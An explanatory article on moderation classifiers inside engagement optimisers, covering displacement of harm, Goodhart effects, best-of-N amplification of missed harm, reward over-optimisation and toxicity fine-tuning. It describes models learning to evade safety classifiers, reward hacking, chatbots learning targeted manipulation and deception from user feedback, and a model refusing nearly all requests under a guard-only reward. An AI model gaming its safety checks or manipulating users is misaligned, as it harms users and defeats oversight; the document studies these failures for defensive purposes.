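# Moderation classifiers inside an optimisation loop: do they reduce harmful content or hide it?

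## What does it mean to put a moderation classifier inside an optimisation loop?

A moderation classifier is a model that scores content for breaches of a harm policy and flags anything that scores above a set threshold. Social media platforms use them to find posts that break their rules, and language model developers use them to check what their models write. An engagement optimiser is any process that trains a model, or selects or ranks content, to raise clicks, likes, approval or some simulated equivalent. The classifier is "in the loop" when its output affects what the optimiser learns or selects, not only what a platform removes afterwards.

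A moderation classifier is added to an optimisation loop because engagement and harm can rise together. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter and found that its engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, compared with a chronological feed. The classifier is meant to limit this tendency by penalising flagged content, but the optimiser can avoid the penalty either by producing less harmful content or by producing harmful content that the classifier does not recognise.

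### Scores, thresholds and errors

The moderation model that OpenAI offers to developers is a typical classifier. For each input, it returns an overall true-or-false flag, along with a true-or-false value and a score from 0 to 1 for each of 13 categories, including harassment, hate, self-harm and violence. A higher score means more confidence. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. It also warns that the model may flag even a refusal that discusses harmful content. Accuracy varies considerably by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well the scores separate violating content from the rest (1 is perfect), as 0.950 for sexual content, 0.790 for hate and 0.637 for threatening harassment.

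A threshold turns the score into a decision. A post that scores 0.6 is flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but passes at 0.8. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also flags more harmless posts. According to *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), guards (moderation classifiers placed around a language model) run in production at a small false-positive rate to avoid blocking harmless traffic. This can greatly reduce recall, the share of harmful content a guard catches. One guard in that paper, which reasons in text before giving a verdict, kept only about a tenth of its recall when it could flag no more than 1% of harmless content. Because 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one, there was no range in which to tune a threshold.

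The score is also not a probability of harm, although it looks like one. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) compares a classifier's scores with human ratings on 142,658 comments. Where the classifier's toxicity score was 0.97, the human ratings averaged 0.49.

A classifier can err by flagging a harmless post (a false positive) or by passing a harmful one (a false negative). *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured both errors on a roughly even mix of harmful and harmless items from seven safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose language model asked to act as moderator, flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones, including an exclusionary statement with no explicit slur. Dedicated guard models produced fewer false positives, but several missed more harm outside the kinds of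 content their documentation covers.

Both error rates assume a correct standard of harm, but standards differ. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) includes one criterion under which content is unsafe if sensitive expressions are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant, and another under which it is unsafe only if it gives actionable details of a harmful procedure. If a user's request merely mentions such a procedure, flagging it is an error under the second criterion but may well be justified under the first.

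Researchers have often used a classifier in place of the true standard. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) describes how they adopted Perspective API, a toxicity classifier built by Google's Jigsaw unit, as a standard measure and kept using it after they knew of its validity problems. (The service will close after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.) This habit is a serious problem when the classifier is inside an optimisation loop, because a study that optimises content against a classifier and then measures harm with the same classifier cannot detect harm that the classifier misses.

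### Training, selection and ranking for engagement

An engagement optimiser can work by training a model. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a language model wrote two competing posts about each of 1,024 news articles. Twenty readers simulated by a language model chose between the two, and the post that the majority preferred became training data. From this data, the model learned to write more posts like the winners. El and Zou checked for disinformation and encouragement of harmful behaviour only after the training, so their loop contained no classifier. Companies do something similar with real products. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model and then used it to train a language model that writes advertisements.

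Selection leaves the model unchanged and picks among its outputs. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes a chatbot that generates several candidate replies to each message. A separate reward model scores how engaging each one is, and the user receives the highest-scoring reply. This is called best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of candidates. The developers tested it on randomly assigned groups of real users and compared their average conversation length with that of users who had the plain chatbot.

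Ranking works on posts that already exist. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced how the published code of X (formerly Twitter) assembles the "For You" feed. The system gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, and a model predicts for each of them the probability of 15 kinds of engagement, such as a like, a reply or a repost. The score of a post is the weighted sum

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ,

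where each p is a predicted probability and each w is the weight that X gives to that kind of engagement. In the weights of 2023, as Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, report, a reply counted 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5; X published new weights in August 2026 that cut the reply to 5.0. A predicted reply adds the same amount to the score whether it is friendly or furious.

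### Where the classifier can stand

Such a system can use a classifier in four places: to remove content after publication, to filter candidates, to filter training data, and to add a penalty to the reward. Only the last two directly affect what a model learns.

If a classifier flags a post only after the optimiser has chosen it and the platform has published it, the verdict comes too late to affect that choice, so the classifier is outside the loop. It can still enter the loop indirectly. If the platform retrains its optimiser on last month's engagement figures, posts that were removed within minutes will have few likes, and the next model will learn to avoid similar posts. Human authors also notice which posts are removed and may change what they write.

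With **a filter on candidates**, the system generates or gathers many candidates, discards those the classifier flags, and picks the most engaging of the rest. X's code contains four such filters, which remove posts that the company's language model Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. They are off by default in the published code, and Bekavac and Mayer could not establish whether X runs them. The filters come after the scoring in the code, but this makes little difference as long as the next-best unflagged post replaces each one removed.

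Such a filter changes no model's parameters, so the generator learns nothing. It does affect which outputs are selected, because it removes the harmful outputs it flags and leaves those it misses to compete for the highest engagement score. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) divides the resulting failure into contamination, meaning the unsafe outputs that the filter lets in, and amplification, meaning the extra chance of selection that the search for a high score gives them. (The paper calls a wrongly admitted output a false positive, because passing the filter is the positive result in its set-up. In moderation, the same error is called a false negative.) The size of the amplification depends on the number of candidates and on how well the missed harmful outputs score.

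The classifier can also filter the training data, which determines the examples the model learns from. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In some runs, they used another language model as a judge to remove problematic conversations from the training data. The filter helped in some settings and led to subtler manipulation in others. This can happen because a flagged conversation is removed without counting against the model, while a harmful conversation that passes is kept with its thumbs-up, so the model learns to produce more like it. The updated model then generates the conversations that the filter sorts in the next round.

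**A penalty in the reward.** In reinforcement learning, a model tries outputs and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. A developer can subtract the classifier's score from the engagement score:

R = E − λC,

where E is engagement, C is the classifier's score and λ sets how much a high score costs. Anything that lowers C raises the reward, whether or not it lowers the harm. The pressure also does not stop at the threshold, as it does with a filter: a post that has already passed still gains from a lower score, unless the developer applies the penalty only to flagged content. A related method trains on pairs of answers and lets the classifier decide which of the two the model should prefer; *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) does this with text classifiers and with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations in place of its text.

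Enough engagement can outweigh a penalty, but not a filter. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows this difference in robot control, although at the stage of selecting actions rather than training. A system that subtracted a safety penalty sometimes chose actions it had predicted to be unsafe, because their task scores were high enough to outweigh the penalty. A system with a strict filter never did. But as the number of candidate actions grew, both systems chose more unsafe actions that the safety prediction had missed.

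A model can also avoid the penalty by becoming unhelpful. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training a language model with a guard's verdict as the only reward. The model became almost perfectly safe by refusing an extremely large share of requests. A reward that also penalised excessive refusal avoided this and still raised the safety score from about 60 to over 97 on WildGuard, a different classifier. Optimising for engagement discourages refusals, which attract few clicks, and favours content that is both engaging and unflagged.

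### Reduction, displacement and the Goodhart effect

Reduction is a fall in the total amount of harmful content, both flagged and missed. Displacement is a fall in flagged harm accompanied by a rise in missed harm. Displaced harm can take the form of paraphrase, coded language or borderline content. Paraphrase restates a harmful message in words that the classifier does not associate with harm. Coded language uses words or signs whose harmful meaning is clear to the intended audience but not on the surface. Borderline content is close to what the policy bans, but its framing keeps it within what the policy permits. The classifier is right to pass borderline content under the platform's own rules, so this content counts as missed harm only by a wider standard.

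Displacement is an instance of the Goodhart effect, the weakening of the link between a measure and what it stands for once someone optimises the measure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the idea from a remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary economics to its later, popular wording, in which a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind it, which carry over to moderation fairly directly:

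- Regressional: the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly. Whoever picks the posts with the lowest harm scores also picks posts that the classifier underrates.
- Extremal: optimisation leads into territory where the old correlation no longer holds, such as text unlike anything in the classifier's training data.
- Causal: the optimiser changes something that merely accompanies harm, for instance a swear word, and leaves the harm as it was.
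- Adversarial: people who know about the classifier set out to game it.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. In the paper's proof, which form occurs depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount.

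### An invented example with 1,000 posts

In this made-up example, a platform carries 1,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier flags 80 of the harmful posts and misses 20, and for simplicity it never flags a harmless one. The platform then puts the classifier into the loop of its engagement optimiser, which produces another 1,000 posts. The table gives three possible outcomes.

| | Flagged harm | Missed harm | All harm | Flagged rate | Share of harm missed |
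|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 20 | 100 | 8% | 20% |
| Reduction only | 20 | 5 | 25 | 2% | 20% |
| Displacement only | 5 | 95 | 100 | 0.5% | 95% |
| Both together | 5 | 55 | 60 | 0.5% | 92% |

Pure reduction cuts both flagged and missed harm by three quarters. The classifier misses the same share of harm as before, so its count can still be used to estimate the total. Pure displacement leaves the total amount of harm unchanged, but the classifier now misses nearly all of it.

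The mixed case is the hardest to judge. The total number of harmful posts falls from 100 to 60, but the number the classifier misses rises from 20 to 55. If the platform removes every flagged post, its users see 55 harmful posts instead of 20, which is worse for them. If it only counts flagged posts, they see 60 instead of 100. Reduction and displacement can therefore happen together, and whether the change helps anyone depends on what the platform does with flagged posts.

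The flagged rate, the share of all content that the classifier marks as harmful, does not distinguish these cases. It is 0.5% both where harm has fallen by 40% and where it has not fallen at all, and it is highest, at 2%, in the outcome with the least harm. An analyst who sees 5 flags and assumes that the classifier still catches 80% of harm would estimate about 6 harmful posts, when the true number is 60 or 100. Real data are even harder to interpret, because the flagged rate also includes false positives and can fall just because the optimiser has stopped producing harmless posts that look harmful.

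Distinguishing the cases requires a held-out measure, either human labels or a detector that was not used in the training or selection. The labels have to cover posts that the classifier passed. If people checked 200 random unflagged posts, they would find an average of about 1 harmful post under pure reduction, 11 in the mixed case and 19 under pure displacement, compared with about 4 before the change.

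## How can a small classifier error grow when content is selected for engagement?

In the invented example, the classifier flagged 80 of 1,000 posts and missed another 20 that were harmful. A platform that removes the 80 and shows a random post from the remaining 920 will show a harmful one about 2% of the time. If it shows the most engaging of the 920 instead, it could show a harmful one anywhere from never to always, depending on where the 20 rank for engagement.

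Wachi and colleagues worked out when choosing the highest-scoring response makes a rare error common. They study best-of-N sampling in which a safety model filters responses and a reward model, which estimates how good a response is, ranks those that pass. On a platform, the safety model would be the moderation classifier and the reward would be predicted engagement.

### Contamination and amplification

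Some of the candidates that pass the filter are unsafe responses that it missed. Contamination is their share of everything that passes, which is also how often a system would return an unsafe response if it picked at random from what passed. Picking by reward instead changes that rate, and amplification is the size of the change.

The simplest case is one in which every response in B outscores every response in A. The system then returns an unsafe response whenever at least one of the N candidates belongs to B. If ε is the probability that a single candidate belongs to B, all N candidates avoid B with probability (1 − ε)^N, so

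P(unsafe) = 1 − (1 − ε)^N.

| Candidates (N) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| ε = 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 99% |

A filter that misses a tenth as much harm delays the problem but does not prevent it, because the system reaches the same failure rate once it has ten times as many candidates to choose from. Extra candidates are often easy to produce.

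Models that are accurate on average can still fail when their scores are used to select outputs. Wachi and colleagues construct an example with only two possible responses, one safe and one unsafe, in which the typical errors of both the safety model and the reward model shrink in proportion to √ε. When ε is tiny, a developer who tested the two models on ordinary outputs would find them nearly perfect. Yet choosing the highest-scoring of roughly 1/ε candidates is enough to make an unsafe result likely, because this selection favours the rare output on which both models are wrong.

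### When safe and unsafe scores overlap

Usually some safe responses score higher than some unsafe ones. To handle this, pick any reward level t. Let Ψ_A(t) be the probability that a single candidate is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let Ψ_B(t) be the same probability for an unsafe candidate. Wachi and colleagues prove that, for any two levels t and s,

(1 − Ψ_A(t))^N − (1 − Ψ_A(t) − Ψ_B(t))^N ≤ P(unsafe)

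and

P(unsafe) ≤ 1 − (1 − Ψ_B(s))^N + (1 − Ψ_A(s) − Ψ_B(s))^N.

An unsafe response must win if at least one unsafe candidate scores above t and no safe candidate does, so the lower bound is the probability of that event. A safe response must win if at least one safe candidate scores above s and no unsafe candidate does, so the upper bound is one minus the probability of that event.

Suppose 1% of candidates are unsafe and score above some level, while only 0.1% are safe and score above it. With 100 candidates, the system returns an unsafe response at least 57% of the time. Now suppose 0.01% are unsafe and score above the level, while 1% are safe and score above it. Even with 500 candidates, the system returns an unsafe response at most 5.5% of the time. The filter could be letting through the same amount of harm in both cases.

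For very large N, the level has to rise with N, since a fixed level will eventually have safe candidates above it too. The paper's condition is that there are levels t_N for which

N·Ψ_A(t_N) → 0 and N·Ψ_B(t_N) → ∞.

In words, the condition is that the expected number of safe candidates above the level goes to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit. If it holds, the probability of returning an unsafe response tends to 1. The condition concerns only the extreme top of the ranking, so unsafe responses can be much rarer than safe ones, and worse on average, as long as their frequency falls more slowly at very high scores. This happens, for instance, when the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a wider spread for unsafe responses than for safe ones, and the true rewards stay within a finite range.

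In the paper's toy problem, each candidate response has a 39% chance of being safe and passing the filter, a 1% chance of being unsafe and passing, and a 60% chance of failing. The true reward for a response that passes is 0.8 if it is safe and 0.2 if it is unsafe. The reward model adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe responses and 1.0 for unsafe ones. With one candidate, the system returned an unsafe response in 2.3% of the cases where anything passed. With 8,192 candidates, it did so in 99.96% of them, and the average true reward fell from about 0.79 to 0.20. When the system instead chose at random among the passing candidates, the unsafe rate stayed near 2.3% however many candidates there were.

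The outcome reversed when Wachi and colleagues gave unsafe responses the same error spread as safe ones, 0.2, and left the filter and its contamination unchanged. The unsafe rate then fell to zero by N = 32. A larger search made the system safer in this version because the safe responses were better and the reward model's scores reflected that.

### The experiment with language models

To see which of these patterns real models follow, Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts from three public collections of harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, generated 256 responses to each. Meta's moderation model, Llama Guard 3, filtered the responses, passing only those with a "safe" score of at least 0.95. The researchers used a separate classifier, from the HarmBench safety benchmark, to determine which responses counted as unsafe.

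When an open reward model called Beaver chose among the responses that passed the filter, the share of unsafe selections rose from 9.1% with one candidate (N = 1) to 13.4% with 256. An unsafe response can be selected either because no safe candidate passed the filter or because it outscored the safe ones that did. With one candidate, only the first is possible. With 256, a safe candidate almost always passed, so the first case accounted for only 1.6 percentage points. The remaining 11.7 or so came from cases where a safe response was available but an unsafe one scored higher.

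The researchers then replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the responses, the filter's decisions and the safety labels the same. The share of unsafe selections now fell from 9.1% to 6.8%. Cases with no safe option still made up 1.6 points, but unsafe responses beat safe ones about half as often as under Beaver. Skywork gave more of its very high scores to the safe responses that passed the filter, whereas Beaver had given more to the unsafe ones.

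This reversal is the paper's most useful result for judging a moderation system, because it means that a classifier's miss rate is not enough to predict whether selection will multiply the missed harm or reduce it. That depends on whether the reward favours the kind of harm the classifier misses. There is some reason to expect that selecting for engagement would multiply it, since the Twitter audit described earlier found that engagement-based ranking amplified hostile political posts. But the audit covered posts in general, and the posts a classifier misses may be milder or more obscure. For example, a coded message that most readers do not understand may get few clicks.

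The experiment also differs from a platform in several ways. All the prompts were attempts to obtain harmful content, so contamination was probably far higher than in ordinary traffic. Neither reward model was trained to predict clicks or likes. Safety was judged by a classifier, which makes errors too. The rise under Beaver was also modest over 256 candidates, far from the near-certainty of the toy problem. A repeat with Google's ShieldGemma as the filter gave a smaller rise, from 12.1% to 14.8%, with standard errors of about one percentage point on each figure.

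Another limit is that the system drew its candidates independently and filtered them once. The theory does not cover a search that uses the scores of earlier candidates to generate better ones. Wachi and colleagues suspect that such a search would amplify errors more strongly, but do not show it. Reinforcement learning is a search of this kind, because each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely in the next batch.

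Other work supports parts of this mechanism. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) derives a similar growth in false acceptances as a system samples more answers to a difficult prompt, and proposes acceptance thresholds that adapt during sampling. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) finds the same interaction in training data for agents that learn by imitating recorded behaviour. Its method first filters the recordings for safety. It then discards the lower-reward half only if it has a statistical certificate that the filtered set is clean, because high reward and unsafe behaviour tend to go together in contaminated sets. A developer who trains a model on the most-liked posts that passed a moderation filter is also selecting for reward after filtering, usually without such a certificate.

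### Replacing the filter with a penalty

Developers who train a model on the penalised reward, R = E − λC, usually also discourage it from moving too far from its starting point. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π₀(y) is the probability that the original model, often called the reference, produces output y, and π(y) is the probability after training. If the developer maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence, the ideal result has a simple form, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use as a stand-in for reinforcement learning:

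π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp((E(y) − λC(y))/β).

If the classifier gives a harmful post the same low score as a harmless one, both receive the same penalty, so λ cancels out when we compare their probabilities. If the harmful post is more engaging, training therefore makes it more likely relative to the harmless one, however large the penalty is.

The 1,000 invented posts show how this works out. Suppose that harmful posts score 2 for engagement and harmless ones 1, and that the classifier gives 0.9 to the harm it flags and 0.1 to everything else. With λ = 2 and β = 0.5, the formula gives these shares of output:

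| | Flagged harm | Missed harm | All harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 8% | 2% | 10% |
| Engagement alone | 36% | 9% | 45% |
| Engagement with penalty | 2% | 14% | 16% |

The penalty cut total harm by almost two thirds compared with optimising for engagement alone. But total harm was still more than half again as high as before any optimisation, even though flagged harm had fallen by nearly three quarters. Raising λ further would remove the remaining flagged harm but leave missed harm at about 14%. If harmful posts were less engaging than harmless ones, optimising for engagement would itself reduce missed harm.

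This calculation only shifts probability among existing kinds of post. A model in training may also learn new ways to lower its score, and the calculation does not show whether it would do so by gaming the classifier or by becoming less harmful.

### What the objective leaves out

Missed harm matters but is left out of the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study the general problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives an optimiser an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so improving one attribute eventually means reducing another. They prove that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the objective ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it a little further to improve an attribute that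 the objective includes.

The paper's example is a content recommendation system. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the objective includes only the first two because the others are hard to measure. No value can go below zero, and the squares of the four values can total at most 100. Suppose the system starts with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, which add up to 16. As the optimiser shifts resources towards the two measured attributes, it may pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, which raises the total to 20. If it continues until its objective is maximised, the values are about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. The measured score has then risen from 2 to about 14, but the total has fallen to about 14, below the original 16.

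Another theorem gives the conditions under which this decline is unavoidable and unlimited. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns on every attribute and some technical assumptions satisfy the first requirement.

A moderation classifier adds the absence of recognisable harm to the objective, but the objective still omits the absence of unrecognised harm. The theorem then predicts pressure towards unrecognised harm, but it applies to moderation only if avoiding that harm reduces engagement, and on many topics it may not. The theorem also assumes that optimisation continues without end, whereas real systems stop, and they may stop while the total is still rising.

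Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. One is to hold constant the attributes that the objective leaves out, which is difficult when the designer cannot list them. The other is to revise the objective at regular intervals so that it always includes the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement if the optimiser changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts, and if it sacrifices omitted attributes only where the objective gains from it. If the optimiser might also sacrifice them for no gain, the worst case is so bad that the person should switch the system off at once.

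Retraining a classifier on newly discovered harm is like retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, repeatedly retraining reward models this way slows the growth of errors, but each round helps less than the one before.

Rewarding engagement itself can cause a related problem, because a platform may value it mainly as a sign that its users are satisfied. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that rewarding a means in itself, even slightly, can cause severe misalignment. In its example, the agent receives a reward of M for reaching the final goal but must then wait a very long time. If the reward function also gives just M/20 for remaining at an intermediate step, the best strategy is to stay there indefinitely. A classifier that penalises harmful posts does not correct this error, because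 the platform still rewards clicks for their own sake.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Keeping the trained model close to the original in KL divergence can fail completely as a safeguard, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. It seems a natural safeguard because the classifier and the engagement model were presumably accurate on the original's output. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and ask how much true value remains when a system maximises U under a KL penalty.

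How much a small classifier error can grow depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. Suppose a model shifts a probability of 1/1,000 onto outputs whose error exceeds 1,000, which raises the average reward by about 1 or somewhat more. If errors above t originally had probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail, the KL divergence from the original distribution is only about 0.013. If they had probability e^(−t), it is about 0.99. As the error threshold rises and the shifted probability falls in proportion, the divergence goes to zero in the heavy-tailed case but stays close to 1 in the exponential one.

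When errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model and delivering no more true value. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, then true value with no upper bound grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. When they measured two open reward models, the scores looked consistent with light tails.

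The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value follows a normal distribution around zero and the reward is wrong only for outputs of middling value, with errors that average zero. Selecting for ever higher reward still ends with outputs whose true value averages zero, because the highest rewards go to those middling outputs. Classifier errors are not independent of harm either, since every miss is by definition a harmful post that scored too low.

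In R = E − λC, the classifier's score lies between 0 and 1, so its error can add at most λ to the reward, and any heavy tail must come from the engagement term. Raw counts of views or shares are a likely source, since a few posts attract enormous numbers, while a weighted sum of predicted probabilities, like the one X uses, has a maximum. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but the amplification that Wachi and colleagues describe can still occur. Their example with two responses has bounded scores, yet the unsafe response is selected almost every time once N is large, because it needs to score only slightly higher than the safe one.

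### Over-optimisation since 2022

Researchers had measured the general effect before anyone applied it to safety filters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by letting one large reward model play the part of the true standard. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The true score first rose and then fell, while the score under optimisation kept rising. For best-of-N sampling, the true score followed

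R = d(α − βd), with d = √KL,

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model (this β is not the weight of the KL penalty). The peak is at d = α/2β, and everything beyond it is over-optimisation. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results.

For best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence from the original model is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is only about 3.6 at N = 100. In the simplest case above, a 1% error became a 63% failure rate at that same N. Gao and colleagues also note that a very small but well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early and did not raise the true score a model could reach at a given distance from the original.

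Later work has extended these findings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model. Aouad and colleagues asked how far from the original a model can safely go, given the amount of data behind the reward model. With M human comparisons and a KL budget of K, they find that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

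√min(log M, K).

Optimising beyond about log M, where M is the number of labelled comparisons, brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. Collecting ten times as many labels raises log M by only 2.3, so a developer who does so can optimise only slightly further before running that risk. The paper's experiments, which used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, closely matched the predicted dependence on data. However, as in the work of Gao and colleagues, a reward model stood in for human judges, in this case one with 70 billion parameters.

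Depending on conditions, the true score can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, according to an analysis cited in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). The paper also gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same constant for every output. This reward still ranks outputs perfectly, so no amount of selection does any damage. The effect of errors depends on how they relate to the outputs that optimisation favours, which is consistent with the Beaver and Skywork results.

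### What staying close to the reference can repair

If KL divergence is too weak a restraint, a stricter measure may help. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-N sampling gets worse once N passes a critical value, and propose a method that penalises the chi-squared divergence instead. With this method, adding candidates beyond a certain point no longer makes the results worse. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) explains the difference between the two penalties: an output's probability grows exponentially with its reward under a KL penalty but only linearly under a chi-squared penalty, so an extreme score has much less effect.

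Wachi and colleagues apply the idea to the candidates that pass a safety filter. Their reference distribution is the original model's output after filtering, with no selection by reward. Let κ be the contamination, and let the coverage coefficient be

C = Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y),

which equals 1 when the final system matches the reference and grows as the system concentrates on fewer outputs. (This C is unrelated to the classifier's score.) Then the probability of returning an unsafe response differs from κ by at most

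√((C − 1) · κ(1 − κ)).

This bound does not depend on the number of candidates. With κ = 1% and C = 2, the system returns an unsafe response at most 11% of the time, whether it draws a hundred candidates or a million. In the toy problem, a method built on this principle kept the unsafe rate between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N, and the true reward stayed near its original level. Weakening the restraint to a fiftieth of its strength raised the unsafe rate at N = 8,192 to 15%.

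Such a limit cannot remove harm that has already passed the filter. Even a system with C = 1 returns unsafe responses at rate κ, and only a better classifier lowers κ. The limit can also make results less safe when the reward ranks safe responses higher, because it restrains a search that favours them. With Skywork as the reward model and 256 candidates, the restrained method returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain selection of the top score.

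The limit would also restrict gains in engagement. The same inequality applies to any quantity, so with C = 2 average engagement can rise by at most one standard deviation above its level in the reference. A company that wants a larger gain from its engagement optimiser has a reason to loosen the limit.

The guarantee also depends on a fixed reference. A developer may instead use the model from one training round as the reference for the next, which resets the limit on how far the model can move. Even if no single round moves the model very far, the changes can add up. If each round doubled the odds that an output is missed harm, the share of such outputs would rise from 1% to 56% after seven rounds.

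## What happens when a language model is trained against a toxicity classifier?

After developers train a language model against a toxicity classifier, the classifier usually flags fewer of the model's outputs. It is harder to tell whether the outputs have become less toxic. Most of this research uses Perspective API's definition, which counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. None of the experiments below rewards engagement, so they isolate the effect of the classifier.

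In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz trained a model to be less toxic, then tested it with detectors not used in training. They chose a version of Gemma-3-1B, a small open model from Google, that had no safety training, because the instruction-tuned version produced hardly any toxic responses. Each prompt contained a toxic comment from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million public comments, and an instruction to respond to it.

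### Preference pairs from a classifier or a probe

For each of 10,000 comments, the model wrote five responses. A text classifier scored all five, and Wehner and Fritz labelled the least toxic one "chosen" and the most toxic one "rejected". They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, DPO minimises

−log σ(β log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))),

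where π₀ and π are again a response's probabilities under the original model and the model in training, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss falls as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one. The constant β, here 0.1, controls how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point.

In other runs, Wehner and Fritz used probes to choose the pairs, either a single probe or an average of ten. Each probe was a logistic regression trained on 500 responses that the text classifier had labelled. It estimated the probability of toxicity from the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while writing.

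They also kept two probes out of the training and trained two new ones on the finished model's activations. They scored all of them by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen toxic response a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

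| Who chose the pairs | Toxicity rate | AUC of training probes | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.23 | | | |
| Text classifier | 0.11 | | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Training on the classifier's choices halved the toxicity rate but also made toxic responses harder for the probes to detect. Training on a probe's choices reduced toxicity slightly less and left the probes more accurate.

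### Why the fall does not prove a reduction

The same text classifier chose the pairs and measured the toxicity rate, so the fall to 0.11 does not rule out displacement. The runs with probes give somewhat better evidence, because the text classifier did not choose their pairs and still measured a fall to 0.14 or 0.15. But the probes were trained on the classifier's labels, so they may miss the same toxic text.

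The test was also small, with 100 prompts and a single training run for each method. The fall from 23 toxic responses to 11 is a little over two standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The gap between the classifier's 0.11 and the single probe's 0.14 is only three responses. The AUC figures may be just as uncertain. If Wehner and Fritz computed them on the same 100 responses, the 0.866 is based on about 11 toxic ones and has a standard error of around 0.07, as large as the gap between 0.866 and 0.938. The drop to 0.770 in the retrained probes is clearer compared with the ten-probe model's 0.992. Wehner and Fritz describe the results as noisy.

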